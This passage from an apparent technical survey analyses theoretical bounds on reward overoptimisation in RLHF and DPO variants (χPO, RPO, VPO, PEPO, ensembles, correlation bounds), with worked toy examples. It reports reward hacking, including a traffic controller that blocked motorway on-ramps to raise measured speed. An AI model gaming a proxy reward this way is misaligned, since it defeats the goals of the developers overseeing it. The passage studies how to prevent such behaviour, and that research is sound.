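The link function z + log z comes from a penalty that adds the KL divergence to a chi-squared divergence. DPO relies on a formula that recovers the reward from the optimal model's probabilities, and the chi-squared penalty alone breaks that formula by setting some probabilities to zero. In the example, response A's probability becomes zero once β falls to 0.27. The KL part keeps every probability positive, and its weight relative to the chi-squared part can be any positive number up to 1 without changing the guarantee. In the example, the mixed penalty is less effective than the chi-squared penalty alone, with a value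 of 0.56 at β = 1 and about 0.64 at the best β, but it still outperforms the KL penalty at any setting.

The theorem rests on two assumptions besides the Bradley-Terry model:

- **Representable optimum.** The set Π of models that training can produce contains the model that maximises the true reward minus the mixed penalty.
- **Bounded implicit rewards.** For every model in Π and every pair of responses to a prompt, the difference in implicit reward, β(z + log z), is at most V.

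Let ε = V · e^(2R) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n), where |Π| is the number of models in Π and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound holds for every comparison model π at once, up to a constant factor:

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

where C is the coverage coefficient of π. The term ε√C is the reward error on the comparison model's responses. βC is bias, because the penalty makes a good but unusual model look worse than it is. What remains of the tuned model's own error, after the penalty has cancelled most of it, is ε²/β. A larger β therefore increases the bias and reduces overoptimisation.

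The best β for a given comparison model is ε/√C, which makes the bound proportional to ε√C. Developers don't know C for the best model they could reach, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose this β from data. They fall back on β = ε, which gives a bound proportional to εC for all comparison models. For the base model, C is known to be 1, so β = ε is the best choice and the margin is proportional to ε.

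The bound can be very weak. Suppose R = 1, V = 2 and log(|Π|/δ) = 1,000, and ignore constant factors. Then ε is 14.8 · √(1,000/n), and a margin of 0.1 requires about 22 million comparisons. Halving the margin requires four times as many. If the reward range and V both double, a margin of 0.1 requires nearly 5 billion, mostly because of the factor e^(2R). Huang and colleagues note that every bound of this kind under the Bradley-Terry model contains such a factor. When one response is far better than another, judges nearly always agree, so their choices provide little information about the exact size of the gap.

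Huang and colleagues trained χPO on a summarisation dataset with 92,900 comparisons. With that many comparisons and the same values of R, V and log(|Π|/δ), the margin would be 1.5, which is more than the entire reward range, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. A log-size of 1,000 is also optimistically small, since a billion-parameter network whose weights could each take only two values would have a log-size of about 690 million. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which conditions matter than for certifying a particular model.

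The proof gives a somewhat better result for the base model than the stated bound. It splits the shortfall into the amount by which the training objective undervalues the comparison model and the amount by which it overvalues the tuned model. When the comparison model is the base model, the undervaluation is zero and the bias term disappears. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz step to the rest leaves a margin proportional to ε²/β. At β = 1, with the same figures as before, a margin of 0.1 requires about 2 million comparisons. However, the improvement is smaller, because at β = 1 and R = 1 the penalty lets the model raise any response's probability by only a small factor.

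Huang and colleagues also analyse a version of RLHF with a separately fitted reward model and a chi-squared penalty. Its bound contains R instead of V because developers can clip a reward model's output directly, whereas controlling V in χPO could mean checking the probabilities of every pair of responses under every candidate model. However, the RLHF version needs a slightly softened penalty, and its bound has extra terms for imperfect optimisation and for the limited number of training prompts.

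In their experiments, Huang and colleagues modified the link function because the probability ratio of a whole response can be large enough to make training unstable. They clipped the log-ratio and, in some runs, raised the ratio to the power one quarter. They say that similar guarantees hold for such powers, with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof.

### An example with four responses

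Huang and colleagues also compared DPO with χPO on the bandit problem where they found no good β for DPO. They started both methods from the same wrong reward estimate. Of the four responses, the base model gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The true rewards are ½ for a₀, 1 for a₁, and 0 for a₂ and a₃. The developer considers only the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂.

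With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the developer may pick the wrong one. If that happens, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless a₂ about 96% of the time and scores 0.02, while the base model scores 0.25. χPO almost always answers a₀ and scores 0.50. It gives a₂ only about 0.5% of the time, although its learned reward ranks a₂ first.

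This contrast depends on β. At β = 0.1, DPO scores 0.43 on the same wrong reward and χPO scores 0.48. χPO's theoretical advantage is that its best achievable error falls faster as the amount of data, n, grows. χPO's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, while DPO's stays at or above a constant divided by log n in a slightly extended version of the example with a second prompt.

The strongest single-policy results need the Bradley-Terry assumption. If preferences can form cycles, a natural goal is a model that no other model beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which such a model has a coverage coefficient of at most 2, yet no algorithm can come close to finding one in both, however much data it has. Matching the base model is easier. If a response's reward is its chance of beating a fresh response from the base model, each comparison between two base-model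 responses is a direct observation of that reward. The three-step argument then guarantees a win rate against the base model of at least 50% minus a margin, even when preferences are cyclic.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another approach keeps DPO's logarithm and adds a term that rewards the model for imitating a chosen set of responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this regularised preference optimization (RPO). Its loss is

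DPO loss + ηβ · (average of −log π(y | x) over the chosen responses),

where η sets the strength of the added term. This term is the ordinary supervised loss that developers use when they train on demonstrations.

Adding the supervised loss addresses the counterexample of Song and colleagues, because moving probability to the unseen response y₃ increases the supervised loss even though it leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues give an even smaller example. Responses a, b and c have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain one comparison, in which a was preferred to b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. An even split would have an expected reward of 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. With the supervised loss on a, the model always answers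 a, and its expected reward is 1.

The theory behind RPO describes training as a game between the model and an adversary that chooses the reward function. The adversary tries to minimize the model's advantage over a baseline, but incurs a penalty for choosing a reward that fits the preferences badly. The model is trained to do as well as it can against the adversary's choice. This is a softer version of the worst-case search over a confidence set, because it penalizes poorly fitting rewards instead of excluding them.

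Liu and colleagues prove a bound with explicit constants for the winner of this contest. Their coverage coefficient differs from the one used for χPO. It measures error in the comparison model's advantage over the baseline, so it is zero when the two are the same. If the base model is the comparison model, the baseline and the reference policy, the margin is

√6 · (1 + e^R)² · √(log(N_R/δ)) / (4√N),

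where N is the number of comparisons and N_R measures the size of the set of reward functions. With R = 1 and log(N_R/δ) = 1,000, a margin of 0.1 takes about 7 million comparisons. This is the same order of magnitude as the χPO requirement.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. If the base model wrote both responses in every pair, this choice is in theory at least as protective as using the base model's own responses, because under the Bradley-Terry model the preferred responses have a higher average reward. This reasoning does not apply when other models wrote the pairs.

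The value-incentivised preference optimization (VPO) of Cen and colleagues leads to nearly the same loss. They take the loss for fitting the reward model and add α times the highest penalised value that any model could achieve under that reward. Reward functions that allow a higher value therefore have to fit the data better to be chosen. This added term is meaningful only if the reward has a fixed zero point, so they require the reward to average zero under a chosen model, which can be the base model. If the base model is chosen, the extra term in the loss is proportional to KL(π_base ‖ π), the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty.

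The theorem covers only rewards that are linear in known features. It bounds the shortfall from the best KL-penalised value, and the bound shrinks as 1/√N. However, one term in the bound depends on how well the data cover the tuned model, so this isn't a pure single-policy guarantee.

A direct comparison with the base model is simpler. Cen and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, VPO's model is also the winner of a contest like the one behind RPO. The base model is guaranteed a score in that contest equal to the loss of the best-fitting reward divided by α. The winner must do at least as well when the adversary picks the true reward. It follows that

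J(π̂) ≥ J(π_base) + β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_base) − (ℓ_true − ℓ_fit)/α,

where ℓ_true and ℓ_fit are the total losses of the true reward and the best-fitting reward on the preference data. The margin thus measures how far the best fit has fitted noise. With d features and plenty of data, the difference in losses averages about d/2. Cen and colleagues set α = √N, so for 1,000 features the margin falls to 0.1 at about 25 million comparisons. A larger α gives a smaller margin, but also holds the model closer to its base.

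### The dispute over convexity

Both derivations reverse the order of choices between the model and the adversary, a step that Huang and colleagues reject for neural networks. In the theory, the model is chosen first and the adversary then picks the worst reward function for it. The loss that developers can minimise is derived from the reverse order, in which the adversary picks a reward function first and the model is chosen in response.

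The order makes no difference if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Liu and colleagues need only a somewhat weaker property, which they call "convex-like". Linear rewards satisfy it, but Huang and colleagues argue that neural networks with a fixed architecture do not, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally a function that no single network of the same size can represent.

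In the four-response example, when neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data, the two candidate rewards fit equally well and give the adversary the same score. If the adversary commits to the wrong one, the model gives a₂ too often. A convex set would also contain the average of the two rewards, which assigns ½ to both a₁ and a₂. The adversary would choose this average because the model can earn less under it, and the model's best response would be mostly a₀. If the model moves first, it reaches a similar outcome without convexity, because it has to account for both rewards.

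Huang and colleagues prove that, in the version with two prompts, DPO with a supervised loss has at least a 6% chance of falling short of a well-covered model, whatever the values of β and the strength of the supervised term. The shortfall is at least 1/16 when β is below 1/(2 log n), and at least a constant divided by log n when β is larger. χPO's shortfall in the same problem is of order 1/√n.

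The two sets of results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues prove that the method works under a condition, and Huang and colleagues prove that the condition cannot simply be dropped. It is less clear whether the failure occurs in practice. The counterexample allows only two reward functions and assumes that ties are broken in the worst way, whereas a large network can represent many functions, including close approximations to many averages. The counterexample removes the guarantee for language models, but it does not show that the supervised loss fails to help them. χPO's theorem avoids convexity but requires that the network can represent the optimum, which is also hard to verify.

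### Ensembles of reward models

A more direct way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same preferences and see where they disagree. Developers can then train on the average score, on the lowest score, or on the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are cases or approximations of one formula. If the ensemble gives a distribution of possible rewards for a response, the pessimistic reward is

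r_low = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)).

This is the lowest value an adversary can reach by shifting the distribution, where the value is the average reward plus β times the KL divergence of the shifted distribution from the original. As β grows, the formula approaches the original average reward, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β). This β need not equal the β in the training penalty, but Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, which leaves no extra setting to tune.

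Suppose that ten reward models agree on A and B in the three-response example, but eight give C a score of 5 and two give it −1. Training with a KL penalty at β = 1 then has these results:

| Score used for C | Reward of C | True value of tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.8 | 0.39 |
| Pessimistic formula, β = 1 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Lowest | −1 | 0.72 |

Averaging leaves the model worse than its base, at 0.48, even though two of the ten models gave the right score. The pessimistic formula prevents this, although it still estimates C's reward above the true value of −1.

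Hahami and colleagues do not prove a bound on the tuned model's performance. The three-step argument would give one if r_low were below the true reward with high probability, but the formula alone cannot ensure that. The disagreement among the ensemble's reward models must also match the ensemble's actual error, and disagreement is hard to estimate from a few models. With five reward models and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%.

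Shared errors are a more serious problem. If all ten reward models gave C a score of 5, the variance would be zero, every rule would leave the score at 5, and the tuned model would again fall to −0.05. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can easily share such an error when the only evidence about a response is one accidental judgement. They will also share an error if the judges consistently prefer the worse response.

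## Theorems when the responses come from other models or the reference is poor

Most theorems on pessimistic training assume that the base model wrote the responses in the preference data. Public datasets often break this assumption. UltraFeedback is a common example. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses it in its experiments. Language models from a varied pool that included GPT-4 wrote four responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them. The version for preference training pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three. When a developer tunes a small open model on these pairs, the data policy differs from the reference policy. The developer also cannot compute the data policy's probabilities, because some of the models that wrote the responses are proprietary.

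### What the mismatch costs

A model's coverage coefficient is the ratio of its probabilities to the data policy's, averaged over the model's own responses. The base model's coefficient is 1 when it generated the responses in the data. If the base model gives some response with probability 0.6 and the data policy gives it with probability 0.01, the ratio is 60, and that response alone adds 0.6 × 60 = 36 to the coefficient. The margin in the three-step argument for pessimism grows with the square root of the coefficient, so it is at least six times as large, and restoring it to its original size takes at least 36 times as many comparisons. If the data policy never gives a response that the base model gives, the coefficient is infinite and the argument gives no guarantee.

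Pessimism can itself make the model worse. Suppose the base model gives response X 60% of the time and response Y the other 40%. The true reward is 1 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the average reward is 0.8. If the training data come from other models that rarely gave X, a developer who lowers uncertain rewards might score X at 0 and Y at 0.4. Training on these estimates with a KL penalty at β = 0.25 cuts the share of X to 23% and the average reward to 0.62. Both estimates are below the true rewards, as the argument for pessimism requires, but they favour the response that the data cover better, which is not the one the base model gives most often.

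The chi-squared penalty in χPO has a related problem because it measures distance from the reference policy, while the uncertainty depends on the data policy. The earlier proof limits the possible loss to s²/(4β), where s² is the variance of the reward error over the base model's responses. With a probability ratio of 60, this variance can be up to 60 times the variance over the data.

### PEPO

Barla and colleagues designed pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO) for an unknown data policy. It works as follows:

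1. Split the preference pairs into L disjoint subsets.
2. Train one copy of the model on each subset, using a version of the DPO loss that allows for ties. The copies share the base model's frozen weights and differ only in small added components.
3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any copy gives it, and lower it further if the data contain few comparisons with that response.
4. Rescale these numbers so that they sum to one, and sample responses from the result.

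The loss allows for ties because the Bradley-Terry model cannot be pessimistic about both responses in a pair. Its two winning chances sum to one, so an underestimate of one is an overestimate of the other. If t is the difference in implicit reward between responses a and b, PEPO instead uses

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t) + λ · e^(−t/2)),

and assigns the remaining probability to a tie. Setting λ = 0 recovers the Bradley-Terry model. At t = 1 and λ = 1, a wins 51% of the time and b 19%, compared with 73% and 27% without ties. The recorded judgements contain no ties, so λ serves only to express uncertainty. In the theory it shrinks as a pair accumulates comparisons. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two equally good responses have a 45% chance of a tie after two comparisons and less than 2% after 200.

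The final model is

π_out(y | x) ∝ (lowest π_ℓ(y | x) over the L copies) · e^(−B · p_tie(x, y)/β),

where p_tie is an upper bound on the chance that y ties with a response from the data, and B is a constant that depends on the reward range. This is the exact KL-penalised optimum when each response has the lowest implicit reward that any copy gives it, minus B · p_tie. Nothing in the formula requires the data policy's probabilities.

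In the wrong-reward example, response C wins its only comparison. Disjoint subsets confine that accident to one copy. Suppose L = 3, β = 1 and that copy scores C at 5, while the other two, which never saw C, score it at 0. All three score A and B correctly. Leaving out the tie penalty, the calculation is:

| Response | Copy that saw C | Other two copies | Lowest | PEPO after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
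| A | 0.151 | 0.271 | 0.151 | 0.270 |
| B | 0.402 | 0.723 | 0.402 | 0.720 |
| C | 0.448 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

PEPO's average true reward is 0.71, compared with 0.48 for the base model and −0.05 for the copy that saw C. Like other ensembles, PEPO does not protect against errors that all its copies share.

Rescaling requires summing over every possible response, which is impossible for a language model. PEPO avoids the sum by rejection sampling. It draws a response from one copy and keeps it with a probability equal to the response's unscaled PEPO value divided by the probability that copy assigns it. The expected number of draws is one over the sum of the unscaled values, or about 1.8 in the example. With real models, the copies' probabilities diverged until almost every draw was rejected. Barla and colleagues capped attempts at about 16 per answer, and an evaluation on 805 prompts still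 took about 80 hours on one A100 processor.

For most of their experiments, they therefore applied the lowest-probability rule to one token at a time, which the theorem does not cover. They also used the same tie penalty for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

### What the PEPO theorem guarantees for the base model

The theorem assumes finite sets of |X| prompts and |A| responses, Bradley-Terry preferences, and rewards between 0 and R. Let J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and let C be the coverage coefficient of a comparison model π under the unknown data policy. With N comparisons and about 3.5 · log(|X||A|/δ) copies, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, up to logarithmic factors and powers of R:

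J_β(π) − J_β(π_out) ≤ √(C · e^R · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N).

The proof follows the three steps for pessimism, because the lowest estimate across the copies, minus the tie penalty, is unlikely to exceed the true reward relative to the data policy's average. There must be enough copies that at least one underestimates each response's reward. For 1,000 prompts, 100 responses and δ = 5%, the formula gives 51 copies, whereas the language-model experiments used two to four. The drawback of adding copies is that each one trains on less data.

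To compare PEPO with the base model, let the base model be both the comparison model and the reference policy. Rearranging as in the exact case gives

J(π_out) ≥ J(π_base) + β · KL(π_out ‖ π_base) − √(C_base · e^R · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N).

This is the exact guarantee minus a margin for finite data. PEPO doesn't require knowing the data policy, but the margin still depends on C_base. With the same 1,000 prompts and 100 responses, R = 1, and constants and logarithmic factors ignored, a margin of 0.1 requires about 8 billion comparisons if the base model generated the responses, and about 290 billion if C_base is 36.

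The factor |X| · |A|² appears because the theorem treats every prompt and response as unrelated to every other. Responses of limited length form a finite set, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of only ten tokens. A useful bound for language models would have to account for how a network generalises between similar responses. Huang and colleagues do this for χPO, but they assume that the data come from the reference policy. Barla and colleagues say that proving a theorem for both general model classes and an unknown data policy is an open problem.

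A small simulation by Barla and colleagues illustrates why the distinction between the two policies matters. The best of three responses made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference policy. PEPO chose it, while χPO treated it as uncertain and chose a worse one. The other two responses were equally good, and the reference policy almost always gave one of them, so χPO missed an improvement but did about as well as the reference policy.

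Comparison counts can also set the size of the penalty directly. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) subtract an uncertainty κ(x, y) from each estimated reward, which amounts to multiplying the DPO model's probabilities by e^(−κ/β) and rescaling. They compute κ from a graph that links each pair of compared responses. If A and B have been compared 100 times, and B and C four times, the uncertainty about A and C is proportional to √(1/100 + 1/4), about five times the uncertainty about A and B.

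With high probability, the true reward is within κ of the estimate. The earlier argument implies that the tuned model falls below its base by at most twice the average κ on the base model's responses. But this bound requires a chain of comparisons connecting all the responses to a prompt, which a dataset with one pair per prompt cannot provide.

### Improving on a reference policy that did not write the data

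A different form of pessimism removes the base model's coverage coefficient from the margin. In *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2026) score a policy by its advantage over a chosen reference policy, under the worst plausible reward function. They study robots, for which the method must also learn how actions change the surroundings. A language model does not need this part, because each new token simply joins the text so far. What remains is to choose the π that maximises

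lowest value over r of [J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref) + λ · E(r)],

where J_r is the average of a candidate reward function r. E(r) is the average difference, over the recorded pairs, between the reward gaps under r and those under the best-fitting reward.

Suppose that the reference policy is the base model and the candidates include the true reward. The argument for the worst-case search over a confidence set then carries over. The base model scores at least zero, so the winning policy π̂ does too, even when r is the true reward, and

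J(π̂) ≥ J(π_base) − λ · E(r_true).

The margin depends only on how accurately the fitted reward reproduces the gaps in the recorded pairs, whichever models wrote them. Poor coverage of the base model now limits the improvement instead. In the example with X and Y, the data contain little evidence about X. The adversary can therefore make X's reward high if a policy gives X less often than the base model does, and low if it gives X more often. The safest choice is to return the base model, whose average reward is 0.8. A smaller λ reduces the margin but gives the data less influence, so the method stays closer to the base model.

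Wang and Zhou's corollary on safe improvement covers only the policy that generated the data. Their main theorem compares the learned policy with any policy that the data cover, and its margin grows as coverage worsens. Their algorithm alternates between finding the worst reward function for the current policy and improving the policy against it, then returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks. For a large language model, each round would require a new search over reward functions, and the guarantee assumes that every search succeeds.

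### Collecting comparisons from the model in training

Developers who can pay for new judgements can instead change the data policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that standard offline training reaches the optimum only if its data cover the prompts and responses nearly uniformly, which is impractical because there are so many possible responses. They prove finite-data guarantees for pessimistic training on fixed data, for training with new comparisons, and for a hybrid that starts from fixed data and adds new batches. They assume that rewards are linear in known features.

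New comparisons help because they test the responses that training has made more common. In the wrong-reward example, the model tuned at β = 1 gives C 45% of the time. Fifty new responses from it would include about 22 of C, and judges would prefer B to C in 88% of direct comparisons. These comparisons would soon correct the overestimate of C's reward that one accidental judgement had left in place.

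Mixing the sources also bounds the coverage coefficients. If half the responses come from the base model and half from the current model, neither model is more than twice as likely as the data policy to give any particular response, so both coefficients are at most 2. If the typical reward error on the data is ε, the estimated difference in average reward between the two models is off by at most about 2.8ε.

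This bound applies to the model that generated the new responses. Training on the updated reward produces another model, which may exploit errors in that reward on responses that neither of the first two models gave. The last model in a series therefore still needs pessimism or a new batch of comparisons.

The choice of reference policy also matters over several rounds. Xiong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference throughout, whereas some related methods use the previous round's model. Under those methods, each round's guarantee is relative to the previous round, so the margins can add up. Three rounds with a margin of 0.05 each would allow a loss of 0.15 relative to the original model.

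### When the reference policy favours the worse response

Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, tuning may not make the better response the more likely one. For a better response y_w and a worse response y_l, the exact KL-penalised optimum satisfies

log[π_β(y_w)/π_β(y_l)] = log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that the optimum still favours the worse response when

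log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] < −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

Suppose these are the only two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the base model, which is also the reference policy, produces them at odds of 1 to 20. At β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises them to about 1 to 2.7.

| Model | Odds, better to worse | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 to 20 | 0.05 |
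| β = 1 | 1 to 7.4 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 to 2.7 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.25 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |

At β = 0.5, the tuned model still gives the worse answer nearly three-quarters of the time, but its average reward is more than five times that of its base. A poor reference policy therefore limits the gain, but the guarantee still holds. If the base model had given each answer half the time, the same training would have raised its average reward from 0.5 to 0.88.

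In this example, any β below about 0.33 makes the better response more likely than the worse one, despite the reference policy. But with a learned reward, overestimating a response's reward by 1 at β = 0.25 multiplies its odds by a further 55. This risk is greater when a poor base model also generates the data, because its good responses appear in few comparisons. In the example, the policy that always gives the better response has a coverage coefficient of 21.

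Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of the preference pairs in one UltraFeedback-based dataset meet their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This does not mean that the model has poor judgement on nearly half the prompts, because a response's probability also depends on its length. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer responses usually have much lower probabilities. Fifty extra tokens with a typical probability of 0.4 each lower the log-probability by about 46, which is close to the standard deviation of the log-odds in the study (46.7).

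The reward term in their calculation averages 0.20, which at this β means an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would then prefer the better response only 50.5% of the time. The reward scores may therefore be on a different scale from the one the condition requires.

### Whether DPO and RLHF then have different optima

Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the optimum favours the better response in every pair. This does not follow from the condition. DPO replaces the reward difference with β times the change in log-odds from the reference policy, and that identity holds whichever response the optimum favours. They concede this in their appendix, but maintain that the objectives differ because the DPO loss always pushes the model towards the preferred response.

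The loss has this effect only if the same response wins every comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1, the worse response wins 27% of the time, and training on those comparisons reduces the implicit reward gap. The average DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is also 1, where it is 0.582, compared with 0.665 at a gap of 2. With β = 0.5 and base odds of 1 to 20 for the better response, this minimum gives odds of 1 to 2.7, the same as RLHF.

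The proof of non-equivalence starts from the RLHF optimum and calculates that moving probability from the rejected response to the preferred one lowers the DPO loss. But the calculation counts every judgement as a win for the preferred response. It never uses the assumption that the optimum favours the worse response, so the same steps would apply to pairs where the paper says the methods agree. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and a network that can represent the optimum, RLHF and DPO agree on both kinds of pair.

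The proof describes the finite-data problem behind the wrong-reward example, in which a single judgement can increase the fitted reward gap without limit. But that problem arises whether the reference policy is good or poor.

Yang and colleagues also worry that training may slow down before the better response becomes more likely than the worse one. The weight on each DPO update does fall as the log-odds improve. In the example, it drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 when the two responses become equally likely. If the reference log-odds were −46.7 and β were 0.1, it would drop to about 0.01 by that point. A model that stops early still favours the worse response, but less strongly than its base does, so it has improved on that pair, although DPO may have shifted probability to responses outside the pair.

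### Forcing the model to favour the preferred response

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds γ times the average log-odds of the preferred responses to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is

−log σ(β · [change in log-odds from the reference] − γ · [1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)]).

With the added term, the log-odds must change more before the loss becomes small. In the example at β = 0.5, any γ above about 0.023 makes the better response the more likely one. At γ = 0.05, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 in its favor and the average reward is 0.77. But for whole responses, 1/π_ref can be extremely large, so a practical version has to rescale this term.

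CPO also weakens the exact guarantee. Repeating the earlier proof with the new objective, the true reward and the base model as the reference gives

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_base) + β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_base) − γ · (rise in the average log-odds of the preferred responses).

The last term can exceed the KL penalty. For example, if the data compare only mediocre and bad responses, the bonus can shift probability away from a better response that does not appear in any pair.

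Yang and colleagues also propose a stricter version that requires the model to favour the preferred response in every recorded pair by at least a fixed amount. They analyse this version but do not test it. The base model usually violates some of these constraints, so it is no longer a candidate, and the first step of the exact proof fails. If repeated judgements of the same pair contradict each other, no model can satisfy all the constraints.

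A single mistaken judgement can do serious harm under the stricter version. Suppose the base model is 20 times as likely to give the better response as the worse one, so its average reward is 0.95, but the only recorded judgement is for the worse one. The constraint forces the average reward below 0.5. A KL-penalised model at β = 0.5 with a learned reward gap of 1 in the wrong direction would still be 2.7 times as likely to give the better response, with an average reward of 0.73.

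## Theorems when the preferences measure the wrong thing

The finite-data theorems assume that the judges' choices reveal the true reward once the noise averages out, so their margins shrink as comparisons accumulate. But judges may favour long answers, or approve of a confident answer that misleads them. More comparisons then only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise.

In the wrong-reward example, response C got a learned reward of 5 by winning a single comparison. Suppose instead that judges choose C over B 98% of the time, although C is the worst response by the developer's standard. C's learned reward then stays near 5 however many comparisons the developer collects, and KL-penalised training at β = 1 still makes the model worse than its base. A guarantee in this case needs some assumption about how the learned reward relates to the true one.

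### A bound from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the two rewards correlate on the base model's responses. In one of its examples, a traffic simulator, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when cars drive as people normally drive them. A controller trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Optimisation had broken the correlation. The paper defines reward hacking as the optimised policy earning less true reward than the base policy, which is the failure that a "no worse" guarantee has to exclude.

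Let ρ be the correlation between the true and learned rewards over the base model's responses, and let sd(r) and sd(r̂) be their standard deviations over the same responses. Write Ĵ for the average learned reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² of a model from its base is the coverage coefficient minus 1, if the base model wrote the data. For any ρ above zero, and any model π that gives only responses the base model can give,

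[J(π) − J(π_base)] / sd(r) ≥ (1/ρ) · { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_base)] / sd(r̂) − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) }.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Shift and rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's responses. Call the results z (true) and ẑ (learned).
2. On those responses, the difference ẑ − ρz has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base model to π changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of ẑ − ρz under π is therefore at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²).
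4. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the average of z under π, which is the left side of the formula.

The earlier proof for the chi-squared penalty used the same inequality but measured the error as r̂ − r, the learned reward minus the true one. Correlation ignores scale, so a learned reward that is twice the true one counts as perfect.

In the wrong-reward example, ρ is 0.52. The bound then gives these results:

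| Model | Rise in learned reward | χ² | Bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 2.10 | 19.4 | −0.63 | −0.53 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Model with the highest bound | 0.92 | 1.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

For the KL-tuned model, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.63. It would rule out a loss for that model only if ρ were at least 0.70. The chi-squared-tuned model moves much less from the base model, and the bound guarantees that it improves.

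The last row follows a recommendation of Laidlaw and colleagues, which is to train on the bound itself. Dropping the constants, the objective is

Ĵ(π) − sd(r̂) · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ².

The bound is zero for the base model, so the model with the highest bound has a bound of at least zero, and its average true reward is at least as high as the base model's. This holds however large the errors in the learned reward are, provided the developer has the right ρ.

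### What a developer must know

A developer can use the two models to estimate the learned reward and the chi-squared divergence. The standard deviation of the true reward affects the size of the guaranteed gain but not its sign. Measuring ρ is difficult because it requires true rewards for a sample of the base model's responses. Expert ratings might serve as those rewards if the developer trusts them more than the preferences used in training.

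Underestimating ρ is safe because it only makes the penalty larger than necessary, but overestimating it can be disastrous. In the example, a developer who takes ρ to be 0.9 and trains on the resulting objective gets a model that always answers C.

It is also easy to overestimate the correlation. C accounts for only 1% of the base model's responses, so a sample of 50 misses it about 61% of the time. The two rewards agree perfectly on A and B, so the measured correlation in a sample without C is exactly 1 and the penalty disappears. A sample of 300 misses C about 5% of the time. Assuming correlation therefore does not remove the coverage problem, although the developer now needs trusted ratings of rare responses instead of more preferences.

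Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that an accurate learned reward correlates highly with the true reward. If its mean squared error on the base model's responses is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, then ρ is at least 1 − ε. In the example, the squared error is 1.3 times the variance, so this result gives no useful bound. It also doesn't solve the measurement problem, because the error is measured against the true reward and can't be estimated from preferences that measure the wrong thing.

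### When the bound cannot show an improvement

A positive correlation does not always make a provable improvement possible. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some model improves both the true and the learned reward, but no model has a bound above zero.

One of these problems has two prompts. The first comes up two-thirds of the time, and the base model answers it with a good response half the time and a bad one otherwise. The good response has a true reward of 1 and a learned reward of 1, while the bad response has a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of 0. The second prompt has only one response, with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of −1. The correlation between the true and learned rewards is 0.5. Always giving the good response to the first prompt raises the average true reward by 0.67, but the bound allows for a loss of 0.49.

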